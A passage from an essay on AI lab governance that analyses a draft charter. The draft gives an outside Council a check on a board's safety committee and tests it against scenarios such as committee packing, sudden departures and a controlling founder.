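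The power to end the rule is a version of Anthropic's old "kill switch", Fried and Reiter's name for the provision that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without its consent. They think the threat of using such a power discourages guardians from acting unreasonably. The twelve-month delay keeps that threat but makes the power too slow to win a dispute over next month's release.

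The draft would need changes for OpenAI, because the nonprofit that runs its safety committee has no shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could each choose one Council member instead. They would also have to take over the shareholders' power to end the rule, or nobody could stop a Council that behaved badly.

### How the draft works in practice

In the first case, a board wants to pack its committee. D and E have voted against a release, and A, B and C want to create seats for F and G. They have to ask the Council, and the seats are created only if three of its members approve within 21 days. The three directors would also need approval to put A and B on the committee, shorten D's and E's terms, or redefine "new model" so that the committee no longer reviews the one up for release.

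The draft allows A, B and C to persuade shareholders to vote D and E off the board instead. But the committee would then have only one permanent member, so it could not allow the release until the Council had considered at least one replacement. The Council could refuse anyone whose appointment seemed designed to reverse the decision, and the timing would be good evidence of that.

The draft does much less to stop executives from hiding information, because D and E can enforce their right to a test result only if they know the test took place.

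A sudden departure causes a different problem, because it can delay a release even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose C and E support a release, D opposes it, and E has to leave the same day to take a job with a supplier. The board appoints a stand-in, who cannot vote for the release. Ten days later, the board proposes H as the permanent replacement. If the Council says nothing, H joins on day 31. The release is a month late, and a rival may have launched a similar model by then.

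H may also be more willing to take risks than E was, but the Council cannot refuse H for that reason alone. The draft prevents directors from manufacturing a majority, but a committee's views can still change as its members come and go.

If E is instead accused of selling test results to a rival, the board can suspend E at once. If E had voted against the release, the company would still have to wait for the judge's decision, so inventing the accusation would not get the model out any sooner. But a member who really was selling secrets could hold up a release for a month.

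The draft also lets the company fill the seat in about ten weeks even if the Council refuses every candidate. For example, the company proposes H, and the Council refuses on day 21. The company takes two weeks to find another candidate, whom the Council refuses on day 56. Each side then names one person, and the judge chooses by day 70.

This procedure resembles baseball salary arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's figure. It encourages both sides to be reasonable, because a judge is unlikely to choose an extreme candidate over a sensible one. But the judge may know very little about AI, and a hostile Council could still cause a ten-week delay whenever a seat became empty. If it did this repeatedly, the company could use the Council's published reasons to help persuade unconnected shareholders to end the rule.

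The hardest test is a controller who wants a different Council. The founder in the earlier example, who has 1,500 of the company's 2,350 votes, can replace the whole board but has no vote on the Council's members. Cutting off the members' pay would take years to work because of the reserve fund. A new age or term limit, such as Magnum used to disqualify Ben & Jerry's directors, would apply only to their successors.

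Amending the charter would also fail without the Council's agreement. The founder could ask the unconnected shareholders to end the rule, which would take 567 of their 850 votes if they all voted. They might agree, especially if the Council's caution had lowered the share price, but even then the rule would stay in force for another year.

The founder could also resign, hire the company's best researchers and train a new model at a new company with no Council. The draft could not prevent this, because a charter binds only the company that adopts it. A law covering every large developer could prevent it once the new company was large enough for the law to apply.
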